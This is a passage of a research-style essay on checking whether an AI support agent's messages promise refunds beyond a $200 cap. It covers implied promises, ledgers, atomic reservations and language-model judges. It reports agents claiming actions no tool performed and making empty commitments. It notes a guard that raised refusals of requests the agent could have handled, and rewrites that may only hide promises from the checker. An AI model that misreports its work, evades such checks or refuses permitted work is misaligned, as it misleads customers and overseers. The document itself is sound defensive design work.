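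For the lost parcel, the rule is to value the promise as though the courier had already confirmed the loss. This makes sense because the shop doesn't control the courier and will owe the full $480 once the loss is confirmed. But the rule must also cover conditions worded without "if", such as "once the courier confirms" and "as soon as we hear back". It also blocks "if we had lost your parcel, we'd refund it, but it's at the depot", even though the condition is false.

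Hedges are even less clear. A customer could take "I should be able to get that back for you" as a promise or as a guess. If the rule treats hedged statements as harmless, it lets through "I don't see why we couldn't refund that", which many customers would take as a yes. If it treats them as promises, it blocks "I'd hope so, but my manager decides", even though the shop wants its agent to be that cautious.

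### Why the words alone don't settle the meaning

Most of these gaps arise because speakers can communicate more than their words literally say. The philosopher John Searle called this an indirect speech act. According to the definition quoted by AU Study Blog (2011), the speaker relies on "mutually shared background information" and on the hearer's ability to reason. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) gives the example "This soup needs salt", which at the dinner table is both a statement about the soup and a request to pass the salt.

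In English, a statement of ability can work as an offer, much as the question "Can you reach the salt?" works as a request. "I can give you the full amount back" literally describes what the agent is able to do, but to a customer who has just asked for a refund it is an offer. Tang and colleagues reasonably excluded statements of ability from their count of empty promises, but a check on refunds has to include some of them.

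Clark tested how people interpret indirect questions by having a caller telephone 950 merchants around San Francisco. In one experiment, the caller asked liquor shops whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5, or more than $6. The literal question needs only a yes or no. Of 100 merchants, 77 gave the price, and 46 of these gave it without saying yes or no. Another 22 answered only the literal question. The merchants heard nearly the same words in similar circumstances but differed about what the caller wanted. Customers are likely to differ in the same way about whether a shop's message promises them money.

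*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how a hearer works out what a speaker implies without stating, which Grice calls an implicature. The hearer assumes that the speaker is being cooperative and asks what the speaker must think for the remark to be relevant. In Grice's example, a driver who has run out of petrol is told that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the speaker thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell.

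A support agent can accidentally promise a refund in this way. Suppose a customer writes, "Can I have my $350 back?" and the agent answers, "Refunds take three to five working days." She will expect a refund, because the answer would be irrelevant if she weren't getting one. The extractor finds only a three and a five, which aren't amounts of money. The same answer would promise nothing to a customer who had asked how long refunds usually take.

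According to Grice, a hearer works out what a speaker implies from five things: the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the belief that both sides have access to all of these. An extractor that reads only the outgoing message can't fully determine even the first. Grice points out that to know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", one needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it and which sense of "vice" applies. Similarly, "I'll refund that today" doesn't specify what "that" refers to or which day "today" is. The conversation log would supply much of the context, and the order database some of the background knowledge, but neither records what the customer believes the agent knows.

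Grice also noted that an implicature usually survives rewording, because it depends more on what the speaker says than on the choice of words. If the shop forbids its agent to write "sounds reasonable", the agent can still accept the same $260 by writing "that works for us". But a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "Refunds take three to five working days, but I can't say yet whether you'll get one." A rule that treats the first half of this sentence as a promise would block the message even though it doesn't promise a refund.

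Searle (1980), in *The background of meaning*, goes further and argues that a sentence's meaning generally applies only given certain assumptions and practices that nobody can write into the meaning. If he is right, the shop can improve its check by adding context, but it can never supply everything a customer relies on when she reads a message.

### Why no list of patterns is complete

No list of rules can cover every phrasing, because two people can agree on a new name for an amount in the middle of a conversation. The rules above also miss some phrasings that their writers didn't think of, and a longer list could include those.

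Suppose one customer received a $50 credit in the spring because her coffee machine leaked, and another received $300, with staff approval, because his leak damaged a cupboard. Each of them calls it "the leak credit" when they write again in the autumn, and so does the agent. The agent now sends both customers the same message m: "I'll give you the leak credit again." Let h₁ be the history with the first customer and h₂ the history with the second. With the cap L at 200,

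v(m, h₁) = 50 ≤ L < 300 = v(m, h₂).

An extractor that reads only m must return the same result both times. If the check releases the message, it lets through a promise of $300. If it blocks the message, it stops a $50 credit that the agent is allowed to give. No list of patterns, however long, can get both cases right, because the two messages are identical.

People rarely announce a name, so an extractor that also searched the history for definitions such as "let's call it the leak credit" would often find none. Brennan describes experiments in which pairs of people who couldn't see each other had to put matching sets of picture cards in the same order. They settled on names such as "the rainbow fish" when one person used a description and the other accepted it. In 46–52% of cases they kept using exactly the same name later, when the set contained only one fish and "fish" would have been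 enough. They were more likely to switch to the simpler name with a new partner.

In one of these studies, people in different conversations chose the same name for the same object only 10% of the time. Someone writing a rule can't predict these names or list every way of introducing one. A customer may ask for "the same as last time" or "what you gave my sister", and the agent can make the offer just by agreeing.

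A list of patterns fails because each pattern sets the meaning of words in advance, while the two parties can change it later. The list's finite length isn't the problem, since a single pattern can match infinitely many messages, and one that matches every message would miss none. This argument doesn't rule out a program that could follow the conversation. People keep track of such names without much effort, and a program that read the whole history might do so too.

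The argument also doesn't show how often this happens. Few support conversations produce a private name for an amount of money, so the problem matters mainly to a shop that needs a binding cap.

### The cost of blocking everything unclear

A defender of rule extractors can reply that the list doesn't have to be complete if the check fails closed, because the extractor then needs to recognise only some safe phrasings.

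Abdelnabi and colleagues built a system of this kind for messages that a personal assistant receives. A language model converts each incoming message into fields from a fixed list, such as the price per night or the star rating, and ordinary code then deletes anything that the list doesn't permit. Flattery and false urgency have no field, so they never reach the assistant. A second filter removes unnecessary personal details from the user's data before the assistant receives it. In tests with 864 attacks, the two filters together reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts against an assistant running on GPT-5 from 60% to 3%, and the assistants completed their tasks at least as well as before.

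So failing closed can work without making the system useless. But the reader in that system is a program, which needs only the price and dates to book a room. The shop's agent writes to people, who also expect an explanation, practical help and perhaps an apology. If the check deleted every sentence outside a fixed list, many replies would no longer answer the customer's question.

The cost of holding whole messages is easy to estimate. Let c be the probability that the extractor recognises a harmless sentence, and let k be the number of sentences in a message. If the check releases a message only when the extractor recognises every sentence, and the sentences are independent of one another, it blocks a share

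f = 1 − cᵏ

of harmless messages. Take the shop from the earlier calculation, with its 99,500 harmless messages a month and $2 of staff time for each one blocked, and assume three sentences per message.

| Harmless sentences recognised | Harmless messages blocked | Share of harmless messages | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48,556 | 48.8% | $97,112 |
| 95% | 14,191 | 14.3% | $28,382 |
| 99% | 2,955 | 3.0% | $5,910 |

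The 80% in the first row is Brennan's figure for 20 synonyms, which is only a rough guide because it describes people choosing single words. At that level, failing closed costs $97,112 a month in staff time, more than the $60,000 the shop would lose with no check (500 over-limit messages at $120 each). At 95%, failing closed costs less than having no check, but still far more than the $10,770 for the looser check that let 40 over-limit messages through. Failing closed becomes the cheapest choice only at around 99%. The real figures may be somewhat better, because unusual sentences probably cluster in the same messages, so the check would block fewer messages.

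Even restricting the agent to a list of safe sentences doesn't enforce the cap. "Refunds take three to five working days" would be on almost any such list for a support desk, but it promises $350 to a customer who has just asked for that sum. "Of course" and "yes" have the same problem. To prevent this, the check would have to include the customer's last message, or allow such sentences only with a disclaimer such as "this doesn't mean that we've approved a refund", which customers would soon tire of reading under every reply.

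The shop could limit the fail-closed rule to conversations that involve money, applying it once the customer has mentioned a refund, a price or a fault and using the looser check until then. Most messages about opening hours and delivery dates would avoid the stricter rule, but the looser check could miss an offer the agent makes before the customer has raised any of these subjects.

The shop could also send a blocked message back to the agent and ask it to state the amount in dollars or say that it is offering nothing. This takes a few seconds of computing time instead of $2 worth of staff time. The agent can also ask the customer, "By the leak credit, do you mean the $50 from April?" Brennan reports experiments in which students typed questions to what they believed was a computer. When it asked whether they meant its own word for something, 94% used that word at the next opportunity, compared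 with 37% when it only used the word in its answer. If customers respond similarly, a clarifying question will often replace a private name with a figure that the extractor can read, but only when the check detects that something is unclear.

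## Compound offers and amounts split over several messages

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I'll refund $150, add a $60 voucher and cover the $15 shipping on your next order." The extractor reads all three amounts correctly, but if the check compares each one separately with the $200 cap, it releases the message and the shop has promised $225. The same mistake can happen across several messages. If the agent promises a customer $120 on Monday and $110 on Thursday, neither message exceeds the cap, but the total for the month is $230.

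The cap limits a total, so the check has to add up the promised amounts before comparing the sum with the cap. Totaling a single message requires knowing what each part is worth and whether the customer gets all the parts or only some. If the total covers a whole month, the check also needs a record of earlier promises.

### Adding up one offer

How the parts combine depends on the form of the offer.

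| Form of the offer | Example | Value to count |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | "$150 back and a $60 voucher" | the sum, $210 |
| A or B, and the customer chooses | "$150 back or a $60 voucher, whichever you prefer" | the larger, $150 |
| A or B, and the shop chooses | "We'll add a gift, either the $20 mug or the $30 tin" | the smaller, $20 |
| A, if something happens | "$180 back if the courier confirms the loss" | the full amount, $180 |

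The rules can be nested. "Either $180 back, or a $120 refund with a $60 voucher and the $25 cleaning kit" is a choice between $180 and $205, so it counts as $205 and exceeds the cap. If the shop chooses instead, it has promised only the cheaper option. If it later decides to send the more expensive one, the check should count the difference then.

An extractor that gets every amount right can still misread how they combine. "I can refund the $150. There's also a $60 voucher" may describe a package or a choice. Adding the amounts is the cautious reading because it can only overstate the total. A customer can also turn a choice into a package by asking, "Could I have both?" If the agent answers "Of course", the offer's value rises from $150 to $210, though neither of those messages contains an amount.

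Conditions on a discount are often easier to get around than they look. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), which proposes a check on the actions of negotiating agents, includes real haggling conversations from Chinese shops and markets. In one, a shoe seller offers a price of ¥379 to anyone who buys three items. The buyer asks whether he can combine his order with another customer's if he doesn't reach three, and the seller agrees. The shop's check should treat such a discount as though the condition were already met, as with the refund for the lost parcel.

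The same goes for an option, such as "$100 off a second grinder any time before June". The check should count the full $100, because only the customer decides whether the shop ends up paying it. An offer of "20% off your next order" has no maximum. On a $1,200 espresso machine it comes to $240, which exceeds the cap by itself. The shop can prevent this by letting the agent offer only discounts with a limit, such as "20% off, up to $40".

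### What the extras are worth

To add the value of a voucher and free shipping to a refund, the check needs a price table. The table could use the prices customers see, which is the obvious choice, or what each item costs the shop. For example, the shop might pay $36 for the goods a customer buys with a $60 voucher, and $9 to ship a parcel for which it charges $15.

| Part of the offer | Value to the customer | Cost to the shop |
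|---|---|---|
| Refund | $150 | $150 |
| Voucher | $60 | $36 |
| Free shipping | $15 | $9 |
| Total | $225 | $195 |

The offer exceeds the cap in one column and is within it in the other. The first section defines v as what a reasonable recipient would take the message to promise, which favors the customer's column. A shop that only wants to control its spending might prefer the other column. Either can work if whoever sets the cap uses the same one.

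The values should come from the shop's catalogue, not the conversation. In another dialogue in *Organizational Control Layer*, a seller asks ¥188 for a pair of jeans and says they cost ¥170 wholesale. When the buyer asks for less, the seller keeps the price and throws in a hat, "normally ¥25". If both claims are true, the buyer is in effect paying ¥163 for the jeans, which is below cost. But the seller had a reason to exaggerate both figures. The proposed check raises any price below the seller's floor to the floor, so with a floor of $90, an offer of $85 becomes $90. With a floor of ¥170, the check would leave the ¥188 unchanged, because the seller conceded a hat rather than a lower price.

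The final wording may also omit an extra that could still be part of the deal. A buyer of bedding offers ¥330 for a bundle if the seller adds a blanket. The seller wants ¥360 with the blanket, the buyer starts to leave, and the seller gives in with "¥330 it is". Nobody mentions the blanket again, but the buyer could reasonably expect to get it because his ¥330 offer had included it.

Some extras have no agreed value. A vegetable seller in the same collection cuts the price of potatoes from ¥2.50 to ¥2 per half-kilo and adds "a couple of scallions". The buyer takes 5 half-kilos, so the price cut is worth ¥2.50, but the scallions have no stated price. The shop's agent might offer a faster repair or another year of warranty. If the check counts these extras as zero, the agent can give away any number of them. The shop could list the extras that the agent may offer, give each a value, and have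 the check block any extra that isn't on the list. A faster repair might be worth zero, but another year of warranty isn't, and somebody at the shop has to estimate what it will cost.

### Keeping a ledger

To catch promises split over time, the check consults a ledger. Its key is a pair, the counterparty and the period, for example customer 17 and December 2026. Let T be the total of everything that the shop has promised under that key and not released. The check may release a new promise worth x only if

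T + x ≤ L.

Here is how one customer's month might look, with L at 200.

| Day | What happens | Change | T afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7th | The agent offers $120 for a scratched grinder | +120 | 120 |
| Tuesday 8th | The agent writes, "As I said, you'll get $120 back" | 0 | 120 |
| Wednesday 9th | The agent raises the offer for the grinder to $150 | +30 | 150 |
| Thursday 10th | The agent tries to offer $110 for a late kettle; the check blocks it | 0 | 150 |
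| Friday 11th | The agent offers a $40 voucher, open until the 14th | +40 | 190 |
| Tuesday 15th | The customer hasn't taken the voucher, and the offer has lapsed | −40 | 150 |

The period needs an exact boundary. With calendar months, an agent could promise $200 on 31 March and another $200 on 1 April without breaking the rule. A rolling total over the previous 30 days prevents that, though it is harder to explain to a customer.

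As with the $25 monthly credits, the ledger should count a promise when the agent makes it, not when the shop pays. Payment systems often count later. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, counts only payments recorded as settled or consumed toward the day's spending, so a request still awaiting payment doesn't count. That is sensible when an unpaid request binds nobody. But if the shop did the same, its total would omit Monday's $120 until the refund went through, and Thursday's $110 would pass.

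The shop can safely release a reserved amount only when the customer can no longer claim it. If the agent withdraws an offer, the shop should keep the amount in the ledger until the withdrawal has reached the customer. An expiry date ends an offer only if the customer has seen the date. If a promise had no time limit, it still stands after the shop deletes its ledger entry at 14 days. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment ledger for agents with a similar rule. If a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, cancelling the allowance stops further use but doesn't free the $300, because some of it may already be spent. If no task has claimed the allowance, cancelling it makes the money available again.

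Sometimes the shop doesn't know whether a message went out, perhaps because the mail server failed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that limits the computing resources agents use, frees a reservation if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. The shop could likewise count a message as sent when it can't tell.

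Offers awaiting a supervisor's approval also need an entry, or the agent could use up the cap in the meantime. *Right to History* (2026) reserves the resources an action would use while a person decides. If the person refuses or doesn't answer in time, the system keeps 20% of the reserved amount and returns the rest, partly to discourage agents from making endless requests. Its budget is for computing resources, which even a refused request uses. The shop has no reason to count an offer the customer never saw against that customer's cap, so it should release the whole amount.

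### Telling a repeated offer from a new one

On Tuesday the agent only repeated Monday's offer. If the ledger had added it again, T would have been 240 and the check would have blocked a harmless message. But ignoring every amount that matches an earlier one would be worse, because a second $120 for a different order would not be added to T.

Software engineers solve a similar problem with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program resends a request. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) attach such a key to each reservation, along with the maximum charge and the receiver, so that lost replies and repeated messages don't break the budget. The shop's ledger could give each offer an identifier tied to an order and a fault. A later message about the same offer would then add only any increase in the amount,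 as on Wednesday.

A program that repeats a request can copy its identifier exactly, but in free text a person or program has to decide which offer a sentence refers to. "I'll refund you $120 for the grinder" may be a reminder of an earlier offer or a new offer for a second grinder. If the model chooses the identifier, it may attach an old one to a new promise. When the reference is unclear, treating the sentence as a new offer protects the cap but blocks some reminders.

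The ledger also makes the extractor's mistakes last longer. If the extractor misses a $150 promise at the start of the month, T stays at zero, and a later promise of $180 passes even though the true total is $330. The recall reported in an earlier section was measured on messages above the cap, but for a monthly total the extractor also has to find smaller promises, because two amounts under $200 can together exceed the cap.

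### Two sessions at the same time

Suppose the customer writes to the shop by chat and by email, and a separate copy of the agent answers each. Both are about to offer her $120. If each copy reads the balance first and records its promise only after sending, both can read the balance before either promise is recorded, and the ledger fails to limit the total.

| Step | Reading the balance first | Reserving the amount first |
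|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chat session reads a balance of $0 | The chat session reserves $120, and the balance becomes $120 |
| 2 | The email session reads a balance of $0 | The email session requests $120; the total would be $240, so the ledger refuses |
| 3 | The chat session calculates 0 + 120 ≤ 200 and sends its offer | The chat session sends its offer |
| 4 | The email session calculates 0 + 120 ≤ 200 and sends its offer | The email session can offer at most $80 |
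| Promised after step 3 or 4 | $240 | $120, or up to $200 if the email session makes a smaller offer |

The next step in the middle column depends on how the sessions update the ledger. If each adds $120, the balance becomes $240 and the shop can at least see the mistake. If each writes the total it calculated, the balance ends at $120. A third session could then promise another $80, which would bring the real total to $320.

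A reservation prevents this only if the comparison and the addition are atomic, meaning that no other session can act between them. In a database, one command can do both:

`UPDATE ledger SET total = total + 120 WHERE customer = 17 AND month = '2026-12' AND total + 120 <= 200`

If the command changes a row, the amount is reserved and the session may send its message. If it changes nothing, the session must not send the offer. If the program crashes after reserving but before sending, the balance will be too high until someone corrects it, but the cap will hold. If the session instead sent the message before recording the amount, a crash between the two steps would leave a promise missing from the ledger.

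Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured this failure with agents that pay for calls to language models. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. Without a lock, all three checked the budget, found enough left, and together spent 69 in all 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation, they stayed within the budget in all 30 runs. The program behaved almost identically each time, so the 30 runs are much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be. But Khan found the same pattern in 11 reports of overspending from public software projects.

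The reservation made those agents less productive. Each had to reserve an estimated 31 units for a call that used 23, so only one of the three could go ahead, although two would have used just 46. A refund normally has a known amount, so the shop can reserve exactly that. It will reserve too much when an agent promises "up to $150" or a choice between two offers, but it can release the difference once the customer has chosen or the bill has arrived.

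Database programmers already know these techniques. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the idea of reserving an amount before using it to O'Neil's escrow method of 1986, and applies it to commitments by AI agents. It adds that if a provider may charge slightly more than the agreed limit, the ledger has to record the limit plus that tolerance. The shop could do the same for a refund in euros.

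The shop could also give each session its own part of the cap, so that the sessions don't share a balance. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget, and the tool subtracts that amount from the agent's own budget. If the chat and email sessions each get $100, they can't exceed $200 together, but neither can offer $120, even though the cap would allow it.

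An early version of the tool accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version. The ledger in *TrustBound* rejects negative amounts from the start. The shop's ledger should also reject them, and should lower a balance only by releasing an existing entry.

### One customer with several accounts

A ledger can add up the promises made to a counterparty only if they are all recorded under one identity. Otherwise, a customer with three email addresses could get $600 a month. The agents also have to share the ledger, because "two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two" (Wei and Xiong, 2026, *Access Control for Agentic AI*). Human staff who grant refunds by phone have to enter them in the ledger too.

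Banks have dealt with split amounts for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions by or on behalf of one person when it knows that they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule, given in eCFR's *Aggregation*, makes the bank count all its domestic branches together and treat weekend deposits as arriving on the next business day. In effect, it describes a ledger that totals each person's cash transactions by business day.

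In 2002 a money transmitter asked the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about a customer who had given $7,000 in cash to each of two agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) answered that the company had to add the two amounts together and file a report. For the same reason, the shop can't excuse a $240 total on the grounds that each copy of its agent handled only $120.

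Deciding who counts as one person is harder. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop the presumption if, for example, the businesses share an address and staff, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds. When one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report $11,000. FinCEN adds that no single rule fits every situation.

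The shop could link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or delivery address. But a strict rule would make flatmates share one $200 cap, and a loose rule would let a determined customer open new accounts. So unless the shop verifies identities, it can enforce a cap for each account but not for each person. A second cap on the total that the agent may promise to all customers in a day would limit the damage without identifying anyone.

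### Rules against splitting on purpose

The cash rule totals deposits by day, so someone with $12,000 could avoid a report by depositing $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. Congress closed this loophole in 1986 by targeting the person's purpose rather than lengthening the period. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another US law at the same time or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

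The eCFR definition of structuring covers transactions of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days, even if the total at any one bank on any one day doesn't exceed $10,000. Splitting $12,000 to avoid a report is illegal, but a restaurant can legally deposit $6,000 in takings every evening, and the bank's records may show identical deposits in both cases. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, but purpose would still have to be judged under a higher threshold.

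US government buyers face a similar ban. Small purchases follow simpler procedures, which gives an office a reason to split a large one. The revised purchasing rules in *FAR Overhaul* forbid agencies from dividing a requirement above a threshold "merely to permit use of a specific procedure". *Part 13* (2025), which shows older purchasing rules beside their replacements, has nearly the same ban in both versions.

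The Army's guidance for staff with purchase cards, *Split Purchases*, helps clarify the word "merely" with examples. A cardholder receives a request for $6,000 worth of goods on Monday and orders them, and on Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 worth from the same vendor. This isn't a split purchase, because the cardholder didn't know about the second request when placing the first order. But a monthly service can be a split purchase if each bill is below the threshold and the buyer knows the year's total will exceed it.

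A ledger can't make these distinctions. It adds $6,000 and $5,000 and records $11,000, whatever the cardholder knew. The shop's ledger blocks Thursday's $110 for the kettle, even though the kettle has nothing to do with Monday's grinder. It also allows $190 on the last day of one month and $190 on the first day of the next, even if the customer deliberately held back the second complaint. Judging purpose requires evidence of what people knew and wanted. Investigators and courts can examine that evidence afterwards, but the check has to approve or block a message before it goes out.

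The shop can still borrow the Army's idea of a known requirement by having the ledger also total refunds by order and fault. Suppose the agent refunds $200 of a broken $350 machine in March and tells the customer to write again in April for the other $150. Each month's total is within the cap, but the total for that machine is $350, so a limit of $200 per fault would block the second payment. The limit applies regardless of why the refund was split, and it would also block a supervisor-approved exception unless staff have a way to record one.

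## Language models as extractors and judges

Most people would take "That's fair, I'll sort it out for you today" as a yes, and a good language model would classify it the same way. The shop can therefore use a second model as an extractor, which reads the conversation and fills in a short record for each commitment it finds. Ordinary code then applies the cap to each record.

Suppose a customer has already had a $50 credit this month. She asks for her $350 back for a broken coffee machine, and the agent gives the answer above. The extractor might return this record:

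| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's words | "I'll sort it out for you today" |
| Type | accepts the customer's request |
| Largest possible amount | 350 |
| Currency | US dollars |
| Order and fault | coffee machine, arrived broken |
| Condition | none |

The code adds 350 to the 50 in the ledger, finds that 400 is more than 200, and blocks the message. This step is deterministic, and a programmer can test it on any record that might occur. But the extractor's reading of the message isn't guaranteed to be correct. If it takes "sort it out" as an offer of technical help and returns no commitment, the code will always release the message.

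*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies (2026), found that models translating plain language into formal logic usually got the syntax right but often got the meaning wrong. These errors limited what the later proof could guarantee.

An extractor can miss part of a promise if the operator's prompt is too narrow. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents that bargain with each other, a language model extracts the seller's price from each message. Its prompt tells it to ignore insurance, warranties, gifts and accessories. That is reasonable for tracking the price of a car, but with the same prompt, the shop's extractor would miss the voucher in "$150 back and a $60 voucher".

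In a simpler design, the model returns only a decision to approve or block the message. Researchers call such a model a judge. A judge also has to do the addition and the comparison, which code does better. When it wrongly approves a message, the shop can't easily tell whether the judge misread the amount or got the sum wrong.

### A checker for promises

Tang and colleagues built a checker to find the empty commitments described earlier. It separates reading the text from applying the rules. They define a commitment as an action that one party owes another within some period once some condition holds, unless something releases the first party. A commitment can be empty because the agent lacks the necessary tool, won't be running at the promised time, or promises that a colleague will act but cannot pass on the request.

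Support agents seem especially prone to promising that their colleagues will do something. When four small models played a utility company's support agent with no tools, such promises made up 27.3% of their commitments, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. The shop's extractor should therefore also count statements like "our refunds team will return the full amount" as promises.

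The checker's first part, the detector, is a language model that reads the user's message and the agent's whole turn. For each promise it records the exact words, who will act, what will trigger the action and which abilities the promise requires. It isn't given the list of the agent's tools, so the agent's abilities can't influence what it counts as a promise. The shop could hide the $200 cap from its extractor for the same reason.

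Fixed rules then decide whether the agent could keep the promise and whether it made the necessary tool call. A case goes back to a model if the promise needs an ability that isn't on the list, or if the detector's confidence is below 0.5. In a separate step, a model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it claims an action that no tool call performed. Code combines the results into a single label.

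Two people labelled 300 replies without seeing the checker's output. They both labelled 100 of them, which gives 400 labels in all.

| What the labels tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: does the reply contain a commitment? | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Whole checker: is the reply a failure? | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The detector is usually right when it reports a promise, but it misses almost a third of the replies that contain one. The whole checker, by contrast, has higher recall than precision. Its recall is measured only on failures, and the yes-or-no questions can find some of those without the detector. Its most typical mistake is treating a polite refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise.

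The two people agreed almost perfectly on the labels, so the task is clear enough for people. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the rules for deciding whether the agent could keep a promise matched the human labels for only 83% of the promises that both had found, presumably because any mistake in the fields given to the rules carries through to their output.

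The shop's agent writes 500 over-limit messages a month. By the earlier leak-rate formula, a check using a similar extractor would release 40 of them with a recall of 0.92, or 155 with the detector's recall of 0.69. The second figure is probably the better guide to "I'll refund you", which is a promise rather than a false report of a completed action. Both are rough guides because the human-labelled replies were about reminders and callbacks, not money.

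The definition of a promise matters too. Tang and colleagues compared the detector with DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in which people had labelled "commissives", utterances that commit the speaker to something. On 300 utterances, the detector's precision was 0.67, its recall 0.20 and its kappa 0.10. The low agreement is unsurprising, because DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining an offer, while the detector covers only actions after the current turn. But an agent can exceed a cap by accepting an offer with "sounds reasonable", so the shop would have to write its own definition and collect new labels to test it.

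The detector did much worse on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations from 2023–24. People checked 49 of the empty commitments it reported and confirmed only 7, a precision of 14.3%. Most of the others were promises inside stories or emails that the user had asked for, or statements about what the chatbot would do in the same reply. A support agent writes few stories, but over-limit promises are also rare, so false alarms could outnumber them even at a low rate.

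Running the extractor only on replies with cue words such as "I'll" or "let you know" would take fewer model calls, but it would miss some of the commitments that the model was meant to catch. In the WildChat estimate, about 14% of the replies with a detected empty commitment had no such words.

### Promises without a tool call, and rewriting them

Even when the four small models had a scheduling tool, they did not call it for 16.4% of the promises that required it. More than half of these promises were in replies that mainly asked a question, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. Excluding those replies, the figure was 7.6%.

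OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, at 1.2%, and the checker found no false report of a completed action in any of its 5,860 replies. It usually told users what it couldn't do or asked for more details. But the checker also used GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model was judging its own replies.

Tang and colleagues also used the checker as a guard. When it flagged a reply, the agent's model rewrote the reply so that it promised only what a tool call had already arranged. This changed 29.2% of the small models' replies. The failure rate fell by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools and by 12.5 points when they had a scheduler. The guard required one run of the checker per reply and a rewrite for each flagged reply. It also increased refusals of requests that the agent could have handled, by 0.8 points with the scheduler and by 5 points with a memory tool.

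The same checker scored the rewritten replies, so any promise that the rewrite only hid from the checker would count as removed. The rewrite also never adds the missing tool call. For a shop with a cap, this is mostly an advantage, because replacing a $350 promise with "I can't approve that myself" limits what the shop owes. But the experiments used single turns in English, so they don't show what happens when a customer keeps pressing after the rewritten refusal. They again didn't compare a promise with the arguments of the tool call.

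### What the model needs to see

An extractor that sees only "that works for us" can't recover the amount, however capable it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested the effect of available information by giving the same judges more or less of it. In one test, three judges decided whether statements agreed with a source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775–0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

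The judges kept 98% of their recall when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered their performance by 2–5 points. The shop could therefore send its extractor the recent messages, the order and the relevant ledger entries instead of everything the customer has written. Choosing what to send is difficult because a search for "the leak credit" may miss a $50 credit from April that nobody called by that name at the time.

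Missing context can also make rewriting harmful. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked a model to revise its answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the task. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any advice, the share rose to 87%.

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a judge that reads the full conversation. Before a tool call changes something, such as a flight booking, the judge examines it using the company's policy and a checklist for that tool, then either passes the call or tells the agent what is missing. Many rules can't be checked from the call alone, because they depend on whether the customer said yes or whether the agent looked something up first. Kang and colleagues classified 29 of the 43 rules in their airline test as ones that can't be checked from the call alone.

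The test had 50 tasks with simulated customers, 24 of which called for a refusal. In the table, a task counts as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The last two columns cover calls that would change something.

| Model used as agent and judge | Passed without PolicyGuard | Passed with PolicyGuard | Calls blocked in refusal tasks | All calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 14 of 14 | 44.1% |
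| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 3 of 4 | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 18 of 19 | 57.8% |

ToolGuard, which checks only a call's arguments, blocked 71–79% of calls and caught a smaller share in the refusal tasks with every model. The difference came from access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with a 26% success rate when the conversation was included.

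PolicyGuard helped much less in other businesses. In retail and in telecoms, it added one passed task out of 114. In telecoms, the agent still handled only 9 of the 88 refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts.

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent calls a tool, so it doesn't check a refund that the agent promises in words alone. To catch such promises, the shop would have to run it on every outgoing message, which would cost more. The language model that wrote the checklist also miscopied a number, giving one group of passengers three free bags when the policy allows four. PolicyGuard could still consult the original policy, but the shop can avoid this kind of mistake by entering its $200 cap in the code by hand.

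### When the writer and the reader make the same mistake

A second model that checks the first one's output helps most when it catches what the first one missed. In a small experiment reported in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026), the second model usually failed to do this. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated executive. When the conversation got stuck, the model wrote a new message, a judge running on the same model reviewed it, and regular expressions then checked it for required wording. Over five runs, the judge approved four of the five messages, but all five failed the regular expression check.

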